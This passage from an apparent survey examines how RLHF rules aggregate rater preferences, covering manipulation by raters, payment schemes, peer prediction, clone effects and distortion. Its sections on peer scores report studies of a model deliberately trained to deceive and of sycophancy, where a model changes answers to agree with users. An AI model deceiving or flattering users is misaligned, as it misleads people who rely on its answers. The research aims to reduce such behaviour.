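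Suppose raters answer without noise, always choosing the response they prefer. Then each rater votes on every question, and the model's impact follows the share of votes. This is voting by issues, so it is strategyproof. If every rater also labels the same share of each question, it is exactly a random dictatorship.

Noisy raters can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose 100 raters contribute equally, and one of them has a reward gap of 1 between the two options in every question. Answering as if the gap were 3 raises this rater's contribution to the model's chance of choosing the option the rater prefers from 0.73 to 0.95 percentage points. Exaggerating more always raises the contribution a little further, but never above one percentage point, the rater's equal share.

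This is a mild form of manipulation, since the rater only has to choose the preferred response every time. If all raters do so, the result is the random dictatorship, and no rater can exaggerate any further. The incentive is also small if raters have clear preferences. When every reward gap is at least 3, the impact of honest noisy answers differs from that of noiseless answers by at most about 5% of the average size of the feature differences.

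In the earlier example, raters 1 and 2 rank three responses a, b, c, and rater 3 ranks them b, c, a. Rater 1 could bury b, a different kind of lie, by reporting a, c, b to help a overtake b. Whether this works depends on what the developer does with the fitted rewards. Suppose that rater 1 values a at 2, b at 1 and c at 0.

| | Honest reports | Rater 1 reports a, c, b |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fitted model picks a over b | 50% | 61% |
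| Chance that it picks a over c | 83% | 72% |
| Chance that it picks b over c | 83% | 61% |
| Rater 1's average value if the model samples between random pairs | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Rater 1's average value if training strongly maximizes the reward (β = 10) | 1.50 | 1.99 |

If the model chooses between random pairs with the fitted probabilities, the lie makes it choose a over b more often but also makes c win more of its contests. Rater 1 loses more from the second effect than they gain from the first, for any values that fit their ranking, because the overall effect is the same as casting a single false vote for c against b.

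If the developer instead trains the model to maximize the reward, only the top of the ranking matters. The contests that c now wins don't hurt rater 1, because the model produces a in about 99% of cases and c almost never. Raters can therefore manipulate the Borda count when it picks a winner, but not when the model follows the win rates without sharpening them.

Under RLHF, whether the lie benefits the rater can depend on β. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, the lie helps once β exceeds about 1.5. A developer could keep β below that, but the model would then often produce inferior responses. With honest reports and β = 1, it produces c in one answer out of 11, although all three raters prefer b to c.

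## Paying and weighting raters for truthful reports

Medians and question-by-question votes are strategyproof because they ignore how strongly raters feel. With payments, a rule can take strength of feeling into account and still be strategyproof. The impossibility theorems cover rules without payments, where raters gain or lose only through the outcome. If raters also care about money, a developer can make exaggeration expensive.

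### Charging for the effect on others

The standard method for using payments to elicit truthful reports is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Participants report how much money each option is worth to them. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which their participation reduces the total value to everyone else.

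| | Value of A | Value of B | Others' total if the group stays out | Others' total under A | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | $50 | $0 | $60 (B wins) | $30 | $30 |
| Group 2 | $0 | $60 | $80 (A wins) | $80 | $0 |
| Group 3 | $30 | $0 | $60 (B wins) | $50 | $10 |
| Total | $80 | $60 | | | $40 |

Policy A wins. Without group 1, B would win and the other two groups would get $60 in value instead of $30, so group 1 pays the $30 difference. Group 1 would pay the same amount if it claimed that A was worth $500. Group 2 could make B win by claiming more than $80, but it would then pay $80 for something worth $60 to it. A group's report affects which policy wins but not what the group pays for a given policy, so no group can gain by misreporting.

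### Fine-tuning for several groups

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company then trains the model to maximize the groups' total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

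Without payments, a group that gives every response some positive reward but likes some more than others can always gain by claiming to like its least favorite response less than it does. Sun and colleagues therefore charge group i

W₋ᵢ(model trained without i) − W₋ᵢ(model trained with i),

where W₋ᵢ is the other groups' total reward minus the drift penalty. The group's own reward minus this charge equals the whole objective minus an amount the group can't influence. The group therefore wants the company to maximize the true total, which the company does if the group reports honestly. This proof relies on an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it does not cover MaxMin-RLHF.

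For common drift penalties, Sun and colleagues also prove that every other truthful payment rule differs from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If the training process uses a value for each reward that is off by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards.

Calculating the payments requires one extra training run per group. One shortcut is to compare the final model with checkpoints saved during training. This needs no extra runs, but it no longer guarantees truthful reports because a group's report affects the checkpoints. Another shortcut is to stop the extra runs early, which keeps that guarantee but may leave the company owing money to a group.

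Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, for example one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humor. A group could get a model that was better for itself by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group, but its payment rose enough that honesty was still its best choice in every case. The proof already implied this, since the company chose from a fixed set of models. The more informative result is that, without payments, groups can use simple lies to get real models that suit them better.

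The theory subtracts payments from rewards, so it assumes a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. A group that would pay ten times as much as others for the same improvement could still profit from exaggerating.

### Auctioning influence over a reply

VCG payments guarantee honesty only if the mechanism finds the best option exactly, but nobody can train the best possible model for every user query. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem with MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply.

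1. A language model writes M candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports how much it values each one.
3. The auction draws one reply at random. A reply's probability is proportional to exp(total reported value / τ), with a correction that favors replies the ordinary chatbot would be likely to give. A larger τ gives advertisers less influence.

Soumalias and colleagues prove that suitable payments make honesty optimal for any set of candidates, even if M is small. Under their payment rule, an advertiser's expected charge is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its report shifts the probabilities. Suppose τ is 1 and two replies would be equally likely without one shop's report. The shop values the reply that mentions it at 2 and the other at 0.

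| Value the shop reports | Chance of a mention | Expected value | Expected payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.46 | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| 2 (honest) | 88% | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.96 | 0.60 | 1.36 |

They ran the auction 1,250 times, on 50 queries with two invented advertisers each. When the candidate writer had short descriptions of the advertisers, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the estimated optimum, using about as much compute as five ordinary queries. Without the descriptions, the replies rarely mentioned the advertisers. The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, so it does not cover an advertiser who writes a description to attract more mentions. Users report nothing in this auction, and only the preference for ordinary replies protects their interests.

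### Weights based on past accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward raters with influence instead of money. In each of T rounds, raters report the probability that one response is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average. It then deploys the model, learns from customers which response was in fact better (p = 1 or 0), and updates each rater's weight:

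new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (report − p)²).

The squared error penalizes exaggeration. A rater who believes the probability is 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the system's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single rater. Over T rounds, plain averaging can have regret proportional to T, which means its average error per round stays above the best rater's. Under their scheme, regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2) for N raters, so the average regret per round approaches zero. However, this bound is loose in early rounds. Reporting 50% every time gives an average squared error of only 0.25, and with 100 raters the bound on average regret doesn't fall below that until about round 330. With weekly rounds, which they give as an example, that would take more than six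 years, though actual regret may be much lower.

Hao and Duan also find that the median is not truthful. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that voters want a result close to their own favorite. Hao and Duan's raters want the system to choose their report as the median, so they may all settle on the same arbitrary number.

In the model, raters value weight for its own sake. But a rater who wants to change the chatbot could earn weight by reporting honestly for many rounds, then lie when an important question comes up. A lie in the last round carries no penalty, because no later weight depends on it.

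The scheme also needs a truth to measure accuracy against. Customers' experience can show whether a summary left out a key fact. But suppose 60% of customers prefer a to b. A rater who is certain that a is better has an expected error of 0.4, and one who is certain that b is better has an expected error of 0.6. With α = 0.1, the second rater has only about an eighth of the first one's weight after 100 rounds, although both reported their tastes honestly. Either rater would do better by reporting 60%, so the scheme rewards predicting customers. Hao and Duan avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that each rater believes their own preference gives the correct probability. Their simulations use randomly generated raters and truths.

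Bonuses for correct answers have the same limitation. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 online workers could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by answering hidden check questions correctly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert checks work poorly for preferences because raters legitimately differ. It proposes paying raters for self-consistency instead, but this does not deter a rater who lies consistently.

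### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's answers, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. Paying raters simply for agreeing would let them all give the same answer without reading anything. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that the original peer-prediction method has this weakness. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change their answers, but everyone reporting 0 and everyone reporting 1 are also equilibria.

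In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for pairwise comparisons that doesn't reward raters for agreeing without judging the responses. Rater 1 compares responses a and b, rater 2 compares c and b, and rater 3 compares c and a. If rater 1 picks a, they earn $1 if rater 2 picks c and lose $1 if rater 3 picks c. If rater 1 picks b, they earn $1 if rater 2 picks b and lose $1 if rater 3 picks a. When a is better than b, c is more likely to beat b than to beat a, so an honest rater earns money on average.

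Suppose the three responses have a true order, all orders are equally likely beforehand, and each rater's private judgment is right 80% of the time. If rater 1 thinks a is better, there is a 56% chance that rater 2 picks c and a 44% chance that rater 3 does. On average, rater 1 then earns 12 cents by reporting honestly and loses 12 cents by lying. If everyone always picks the first response listed, the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

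Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. Everyone reversing their answers pays equally well, because reversed answers are indistinguishable from honest ones under the rule. In a test on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, over 75% had positive average payments with their real answers, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. The researchers chose people of similar age and background to fit their assumptions, but report that the method also worked in less uniform groups.

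The method assumes that raters expect others to share their tastes. A rater whose tastes are the opposite of everyone else's would lose 12 cents by being honest and earn 12 cents by lying. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for judgments that people broadly agree on, such as the quality of an answer, and warn against using it for polarized political questions.

### The Bayesian truth serum

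Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for answer k as

ln(actual share choosing k / average predicted share for k),

plus a term that rewards accurate predictions. The average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

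To see why this can reward honesty, suppose raters know that either 80% or 20% of them prefer response a to response b, with equal chances. Those who prefer a take their own taste as evidence and predict that 68% will choose a. Those who prefer b predict 32%. If the true share is 80%, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 80% | 58% | 0.31 |
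| b | 20% | 37% | −0.62 |

If the true share is 20%, the two scores swap. A rater who prefers a believes there is an 80% chance that a is the common answer, so they expect to score about 0.13 by answering honestly and −0.43 by lying. The same holds for a rater who prefers b, so people with minority views also have a reason to be honest.

This incentive depends on raters being unsure what others think. If everyone knows that 80% prefer a, they all predict correctly and both answers score zero. The serum therefore gives raters little reason to be honest about controversies where the split of opinion is well known.

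### Peer scores in language-model training

Recent work uses these scores to train language models, with other models' answers in place of other people's. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps a small model predict another model's answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. Scoring took about two to three times as much computation as direct judging, and the main theorems do not cover models that deceive together.

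*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a reward based on the determinant of a table that counts how often two models give each pair of answers. If the other models are honest, a model maximizes its reward by being honest too. A model that always gives the same answer receives zero reward.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They sampled 64 responses to each question from one model, each with a prediction of the answers, and used the truth serum scores as rewards. On 100 true-or-false test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, although training did not use the correct answers.

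However, three of the four other models tested showed no significant improvement on this test. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the changes to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute. In one run without the prediction term, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Unanimous groups with confident predictions score zero, so the reward does not move a model out of that state.

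The theory also does not fully explain the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions, regardless of the answer, worked nearly as well as the full score. A variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy. These experiments show that peer scores can be useful training signals, but they provide no evidence about how human raters would respond to such payments.

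### Objections to paying raters

Peer prediction assumes that raters care only about the fee, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with three responses, lying costs a rater 24 cents. If changing a label is worth $5 to a company, the developer would need to multiply the payments by about 21 to deter the lie. VCG payments account for such interests but measure them in money, so groups with more to spend get more influence. That may be acceptable for advertisers, but it is hard to justify when deciding a chatbot's values.

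Raters may also let an AI system do the work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that accuracy bonuses can become prohibitively expensive as AI suggestions improve. Suppose a rater values the effort of careful checking at 10 cents, and checking always gives the right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, so a bonus above 50 cents is enough to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the bonus has to exceed $10 per question. The paper proposes a payment scheme to avoid this problem.

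Peer prediction can make copying even more attractive. If all three raters in the earlier example ask the same chatbot, and it ranks the responses consistently, each earns 33 cents on average instead of 12. The proof that honesty pays best does not cover this case, because it assumes that raters can base their reports only on their own judgments.

Volunteers are hard to charge, because a user who clicks on the better of two answers as a favor to the company would probably stop if asked to pay. Cai and Li add that a platform can't require users to judge the same pair twice, so it can't pay them for self-consistency either. The developer could give everyone a flat sum that covers the charges without changing the incentives, but in the VCG example, giving each group $50 would cost $150 and recover only $40 in charges.

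Flat sums also reward people for opening more accounts, and even without flat sums, VCG is not false-name-proof. Suppose group 2 registers as two groups and each claims that B is worth $90. B wins by $180 to $80. It would still win by $90 to $80 if either one withdrew, so neither pays anything. Group 2 gets its preferred policy for free, and the other groups lose $80 in value. Peer prediction is just as vulnerable, since a person who controls all three raters' accounts can make them confirm one another's answers. Sun and colleagues' payments deter a group from overstating its size, but only if it reports as a single group.

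## Whether one rule can have both properties

Payments can stop raters from exaggerating, but copied responses can still change the result, and weights that discount copies don't prevent exaggeration. A developer who expects both problems has to check how a rule chosen for one performs on the other. The table compares five rules from the earlier sections.

| Rule | Exact copies of a response | Near-duplicates | Copied raters | Misreporting | Worst-case welfare cost |
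|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | Can change the winner | Can change the winner | Gain influence | Can pay | Between about η and order η² |
| Weighted fit | No effect | Small effect if close enough | Gain influence | Can pay | At most order η² |
| Maximal lottery | No effect on the versions' total | Small effect, except near ties | Gain influence | Can pay | About η/2 |
| Median of per-rater fits | No effect with ample data | Small effect with ample data | Gain influence | Gain shrinks as data grow | Can pick the worst policy |
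| Random dictatorship | No effect on the versions' total | Small effect, except near ties | Gain in exact proportion | Never pays | Up to k |

The last column gives the factor by which the best policy's average reward can exceed the rule's. Here η measures how consistently raters choose the response they value more, and k is the number of raters.

When a response is copied exactly, the pooled fit counts each copy as another opponent, while the weighted fit divides the response's weight among its copies. In a maximal lottery, the copies have identical margins against every other response, so their total probability is the same as the single response's was. The median uses each rater's feature weights, which don't depend on the number of copies. Under random dictatorship, each rater's favorite is still some version of the same response.

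A near-duplicate harms the pooled fit however close it is to the original. It also changes the weighted fit, but by an amount that shrinks as the near-duplicate gets closer to the original. In a maximal lottery, it alters the margins slightly, which matters only if the result was nearly tied. It barely extends the range of features available to the median rule. Under random dictatorship, it can become the favorite only of raters who were almost indifferent between their previous favorite and the original.

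Extra accounts help under all five rules, because each rule responds to how many raters hold a view. They shift the win rates in the pooled and weighted fits by their share of the comparisons. They can reverse the whole result of a maximal lottery, or of the median rule's vote on a feature, by changing which side has the majority. Random dictatorship gives them their share of the draws.

Burying a rival works against both the pooled fit and the weighted fit under strong training, since both are Borda counts. Maximal lotteries never choose a response if everyone prefers another, and they are not random dictatorships, so Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that some rater can gain by lying. If policies can set each feature independently, the median rule limits the gain from lying to a multiple of √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Under random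 dictatorship, a rater's report matters only if the rule draws that rater, so raters do best by telling the truth.

The factors for the first three rules come from the work on distortion discussed below. The median's entry comes from the earlier case of a minority with strong preferences. Random dictatorship's factor of k holds when rewards are never negative.

### Random dictatorship

In the earlier example, three types of rater make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the total. The first type's favorite response is a, the second's is c and the third's is b. If raters always choose the response they value most, random dictatorship produces a 40% of the time and b and c 30% of the time each.

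If a second version of c is added, raters of the second type may split between the two versions in any ratio, but their combined probability stays at 30%, and the other two types keep their favorites. Adding a response can lower the probability of existing responses but never raise it, so copying c cannot help b, although it did in the pooled fit. The copy also gives raters no reason to lie, because a rater who is drawn still gets whatever they named as their favorite. Random dictatorship is therefore both independent of clones and strategyproof, for any number of raters and responses.

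Near-duplicates are slightly harder. Suppose the first type values a at 1 and c at 0.99, and someone writes a version of c that these raters value at 1.01. All 40% then move from a to the new version. They are better off, but the other raters may not be. For any set without ties, a close enough near-duplicate leaves the totals unchanged, but no single distance is close enough for every set.

Copied raters still gain. One of 100 raters who opens 21 more accounts decides the result 18% of the time instead of 1%.

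Developers also cannot run random dictatorship on the data they usually have, because Kim et al. prove that no algorithm can carry it out from pooled comparisons alone. For example, in one population half the raters rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, while in another half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, yet a is the favorite of half the raters in the first and of nobody in the second. The developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person, or ask raters for their favorite directly.

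This is consistent with the earlier finding that pooled RLHF can amount to a random dictatorship, because that finding concerns a model choosing between two given options. In that case, the rule can be computed from just the share of raters who prefer each option.

Copies can still affect the single model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use to reproduce a random dictatorship, because it matches the raters' votes only on average over a list of questions. In the earlier example with two equally common questions and 60% support, the model chose the popular option 54.1% of the time in the first question. If copied responses make the second question appear twice as often in the developer's list, this figure falls slightly, to 53.7%, even though the first question contains no copies.

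### Fitting each rater separately

Another way to get both properties, at least approximately, is to estimate each rater's rewards before combining them. This works because the pooled fit's sensitivity to copies comes from disagreement among raters.

At the pooled optimum, a response's predicted and observed win rates have to match only when summed over its opponents. In the 40/30/30 example with noisy raters, the fit predicts that a beats b 53% of the time (the true figure is 64%) and c 56% of the time (the true figure is 45%). These errors of −11 and +11 points cancel. Adding a copy of c repeats the second error, so the predicted total for a is 11 points too high and its reward has to fall.

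With enough comparisons, the fit for a single Bradley–Terry rater has no such errors, so adding copies does not change the scores. If a developer fits the three types separately and averages the results, a gets 2.53, b 2.30 and c 2.07, no matter how many versions of c there are.

Combining the fits can bring the problem back. Bradley–Terry rewards are fixed only up to a constant, and the usual penalty on large rewards chooses that constant so that each rater's rewards average zero over the set. If the developer then takes the median reward for each response across raters, all three medians in the example are zero. After someone adds a copy of c, the medians are −0.58 for a, 0.58 for b and 0 for c. The raters' opinions have not changed, but b now wins because the copy has moved each type's zero point by a different amount. A developer can prevent this by setting the same reference response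 to zero for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by taking medians of feature weights, which contain no free constant.

The median rule is approximately strategyproof and insensitive to copies, whereas averaging the same fits would reward exaggeration. The median rule has both properties only if each person provides enough comparisons.

Meeting that requirement takes many comparisons from each rater. A rater with a reward gap of 3 between two responses picks the better one 95% of the time. If this rater compares the pair ten times, there is a 62% chance that all ten answers agree, in which case the fit has no finite solution. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 62 comparisons of the same pair. For a rater with a gap of 1, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons. A pooled fit for 100 people could use about 500 in total, but separate fits would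 need about 50,000.

Describing responses by features helps because every comparison then gives information about the same few weights. But Kleine Buening and colleagues note that any algorithm's worst-case shortfall is at least proportional to √(d/n), so high accuracy still requires many comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated 15 weights per person on the Community Alignment data, using as few as 20 comparisons per person.

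A developer may be able to collect less data from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe two results for raters with linear rewards, under which two comparisons per person can reveal how common each type of rater is. The developer could then average the types' rewards without knowing any individual's tastes. This requires many raters and some structural conditions, and it doesn't stop raters from lying. Personalisation methods also reduce the data needed, but they do so by assuming that everyone's rewards combine a few shared components. One person's estimated rewards then depend partly on other people's answers, so raters may be able to influence how the developer interprets one another.

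Separate fits also fail if individual raters do not follow the model. A rater who answers like the first type 40% of the time and like each of the other two 30% of the time would produce the same win rates as the whole population. Copying c would then reverse that rater's fitted ranking of a and b. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, some raters scored the same item very differently on different occasions, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

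### When people choose the responses as well

The weights in the weighted fit depend on where responses lie in the embedding space, not on how people label them, so a rater can't change the weights by lying. Weighting to correct for copies therefore gives raters no new way to manipulate the result by lying, but it can make an existing one more effective.

In the earlier example, two raters rank a, b, c and the third ranks b, c, a. If rater 1, who ranks a first, pretends to prefer c to b, the weighted score of b falls by a third of c's weight. If c has a weight of 0.6 and a and b have 0.2 each, b leads a by 0.13 with honest reports, and a leads b by 0.07 after the lie. With equal weights, a and b would have tied with honest reports, and the lie would only have broken the tie. Someone who can place c in an empty part of the space, where it gets a large weight, therefore makes burying more effective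 for an allied rater.

The median rule has a similar weakness. Its limit on the gain from lying depends on how well the comparisons cover the available features, and comparing two near-identical responses provides almost no information. The limit rises by a factor of about 1.4 if half of a rater's pairs consist of near-duplicates, and by a factor of about 3.2 if 90% do. Whoever supplies the responses can cause this, though raters can't do so through their labels.

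The people who rate responses often also influence which responses are compared. Procaccia and colleagues point out that Anthropic had crowdworkers write their own questions on any topic they liked. The usual definition of strategyproofness assumes a fixed set of options, so it does not cover someone who writes a question to attract certain responses.

Economists study the corresponding problem in elections as strategic candidacy. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) considered candidates who care who wins and can decide whether to run. They proved that if a voting procedure is not a dictatorship and respects unanimous votes, the incentives of candidates who can't win will affect its outcomes. Their 1998 draft states that under such a procedure, some candidate can always change the result by joining or leaving the race without winning it.

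For training data, whoever supplies the responses takes the place of the candidates. This could be a company whose model competes with others. Clone-robustness stops such a company from gaining by adding copies. The theorem implies that no acceptable rule of this kind can protect against every new response.

*Candidate stability and probabilistic voting procedures* (Rodríguez-Alvarez, 2003) extends the analysis to rules that choose by lottery. The 40/30/30 example shows that these rules can differ greatly in candidate stability. If only a and c are available, c beats a, and the maximal lottery always picks c. Adding b raises a's probability from zero to 42.5%, so a company that prefers a to c could add b just to help a. Under random dictatorship with noiseless raters, adding b leaves a at 40% and takes 30 percentage points from c. A candidate who likes its own victory best also never gains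 by withdrawing from a random dictatorship, since its probability of winning just goes to others.

### Unanimity

A developer might reasonably want other properties more than these two. The most basic is unanimity, which Halpern and colleagues observe that every standard voting rule satisfies. Ge and co-authors found in 2024 that linear rewards can violate it, and their theorem covers a broad class of losses, not just Bradley–Terry fitting.

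Hollender and Kraiczy show that a violation can arise even with a single rater if the developer limits the size of the weights. For example, suppose a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), and the rater has weights (0.5, 1), so the rater prefers c to b by 0.005. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best fit is almost exactly (1, 0), because the comparisons with a involve much larger differences and dominate the loss. These weights give c a reward of about −0.01, below b's reward of 0. Disagreements among several raters have much the same effect as the limit, because large weights increase the loss on every contradicted comparison.

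Sometimes no linear reward can match the raters' verdict. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a single scale, such as length. A linear reward can favor the shortest or the longest response but never the middle one, even if every rater likes it best. The paper therefore allows a separate correction to each response's reward. Adding 1.001 to the middle response's reward of 1 raises it to 2.001, just above the longest response's 2.

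Their method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. These corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a new response gets only the linear score. A second version of the method also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version's linear reward violated 16.12% fewer of these preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

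The method requires a minimum gap between the rewards of two alternatives whenever all raters prefer the same one, which can conflict with clone-robustness. If every rater slightly prefers one near-duplicate to the other, the minimum gap must remain however similar the two become, but clone-robustness requires the gap to shrink toward zero. Unanimity alone does not cause this conflict, because it requires only a positive difference of any size.

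The argument for putting unanimity first is that a reward that contradicts every rater benefits nobody, but large groups rarely agree completely. If each of 100 raters independently has a 95% chance of preferring the same response, they all prefer it only 0.6% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that large groups rarely agree, and they apply the axiom mainly to written principles, treating helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as three voters. Three voters with the same 95% chance would agree 86% of the time. Unanimity is a sensible first requirement for a model trained on a few principles, but it rules out very little when there are thousands of raters.

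Random dictatorship satisfies unanimity when raters choose their true favorites. The median rule does not, as the earlier case of three features showed.

### Distortion

A developer may care less about axioms than about how well the trained model serves people. Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose by using only comparisons. Different assignments of rewards between 0 and 1 to raters could have produced the same win rates. For each assignment consistent with the given win rates, the best policy's average reward is divided by that of the policy the rule chose, and the distortion is the largest of these ratios.

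The figures given earlier are distortions in this sense. Maximal lotteries have a distortion of about η/2, which is the best any rule can guarantee, and the pooled fit has a distortion of at least about η. For the pooled fit without a drift penalty, Halpern and colleagues also give an upper limit proportional to η². This limit holds for any mixture of opponents, so it should also cover the weighted fit when the penalty on large rewards is negligible.

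Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of RLHF with a drift penalty can grow exponentially with η. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the distribution of responses that raters compare and the distribution that the starting model produces. If the two distributions are the same, RLHF with limits on extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. If they differ, the distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to ηB, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions.

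Copied responses can create this kind of mismatch. If a starting model produces a, b and c equally often but raters compare a pool with two versions of c, the share of c in the pool is 1.5 times its share in the model's output. The logarithm of that ratio is about 0.4, compared with zero without the copy. Keeping the pool close to the model's actual output therefore reduces distortion and removes some effects of copying. The rewards can still depend on repetition, because the starting model may itself repeat some answers far more than others.

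Distortion arguably matters more than strategyproofness, because comparisons always leave out how strongly people feel, while people lie only when they have a motive. Most paid raters have little to gain from influencing a chatbot, so it would make little sense to accept a loss of a factor of k to deter them from lying.

However, the distortion bounds assume honest answers, and in the earlier example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one dishonest rater among 101 reduced total reward by 99%. The bounds also describe the worst case, and they compare rewards between people by assuming that each person's rewards fall between 0 and 1. An average also does not reflect how rewards are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first response fairer.

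### Proportional influence

Kim et al. object that both RLHF and maximal lotteries can ignore large groups. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, a strongly trained model produces that response almost every time. Their axiom of population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least α times the share of raters who rank it first. Random dictatorship achieves exact proportionality, α = 1.

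Pooled comparisons do not reveal anyone's favorite response, so Kim et al. use an upper limit on the share of raters who have each response as their favorite. If 60% of raters prefer some other response to x, at most 40% can have x as their favorite. Their rule gives each response a probability equal to u, its lowest win rate against any rival, divided by the sum of all the u's.

In the 40/30/30 example with noiseless raters, a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time. The lowest win rates are 0.4 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.3 for c, so the rule reproduces the groups' sizes exactly. It can't always do so, because no algorithm using pooled comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses, as Kim et al. prove. With ten responses, such an algorithm can guarantee a group no more than a fifth of its proportional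 share.

The rule is not clone-robust. If a copy of c is added and raters of every type split evenly between the two versions, each version has a lowest win rate of 0.3, and the four values add up to 1.3. The probability of a drops from 40% to 31% and that of b from 30% to 23%, while the two versions of c together rise from 30% to 46%. The increase comes from estimating each version's support separately. Proportionality itself doesn't require it, since random dictatorship would keep c's total at 30%.

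Kim et al. propose population-bounded manipulability in place of strategyproofness. If a group with a share w of the raters lies together, their rule produces the group's favorite at most (w + 1)/2 of the time. For a group of 30%, that is 65%. A tighter limit, u / (u + 1 − w), is often much lower. In the example above, it is exactly 30% for the group that favors b, so that group can't gain by lying.

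In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group could raise its favorite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under maximal lotteries, and 0.09 points under the proposed rule with a setting that leans slightly toward majority favorites. Fully proportional results were less popular, however, with the chosen film beating a randomly drawn one 60% of the time, compared with 78% under RLHF.

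The results for language models were weaker. Kim et al. trained a 3-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences about how expert an answer should sound. The most proportional version reached an α of 0.14, compared with 0.13 for ordinary direct preference optimisation. On preferences about style, the values were 0.50 and 0.38, respectively. Kim et al. attribute part of the difficulty to noise in the AI model that classified the responses.

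There is a strong case for proportional influence where several answers are acceptable and people want different things, such as a formal or a casual tone. The limit on manipulation also applies to whole groups that lie together, which strategyproofness does not cover. But it allows some gain from lying, and it depends on the number of accounts, not people, so a group can raise its limit by registering more accounts.

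Proportionality is harder to defend when one answer is much better than the rest. Kim et al. prove that no rule can satisfy their axiom and also always choose a response that beats every other head to head. A developer who wants the majority's answer on safety questions and a proportional mix on style questions would need a different rule for each.
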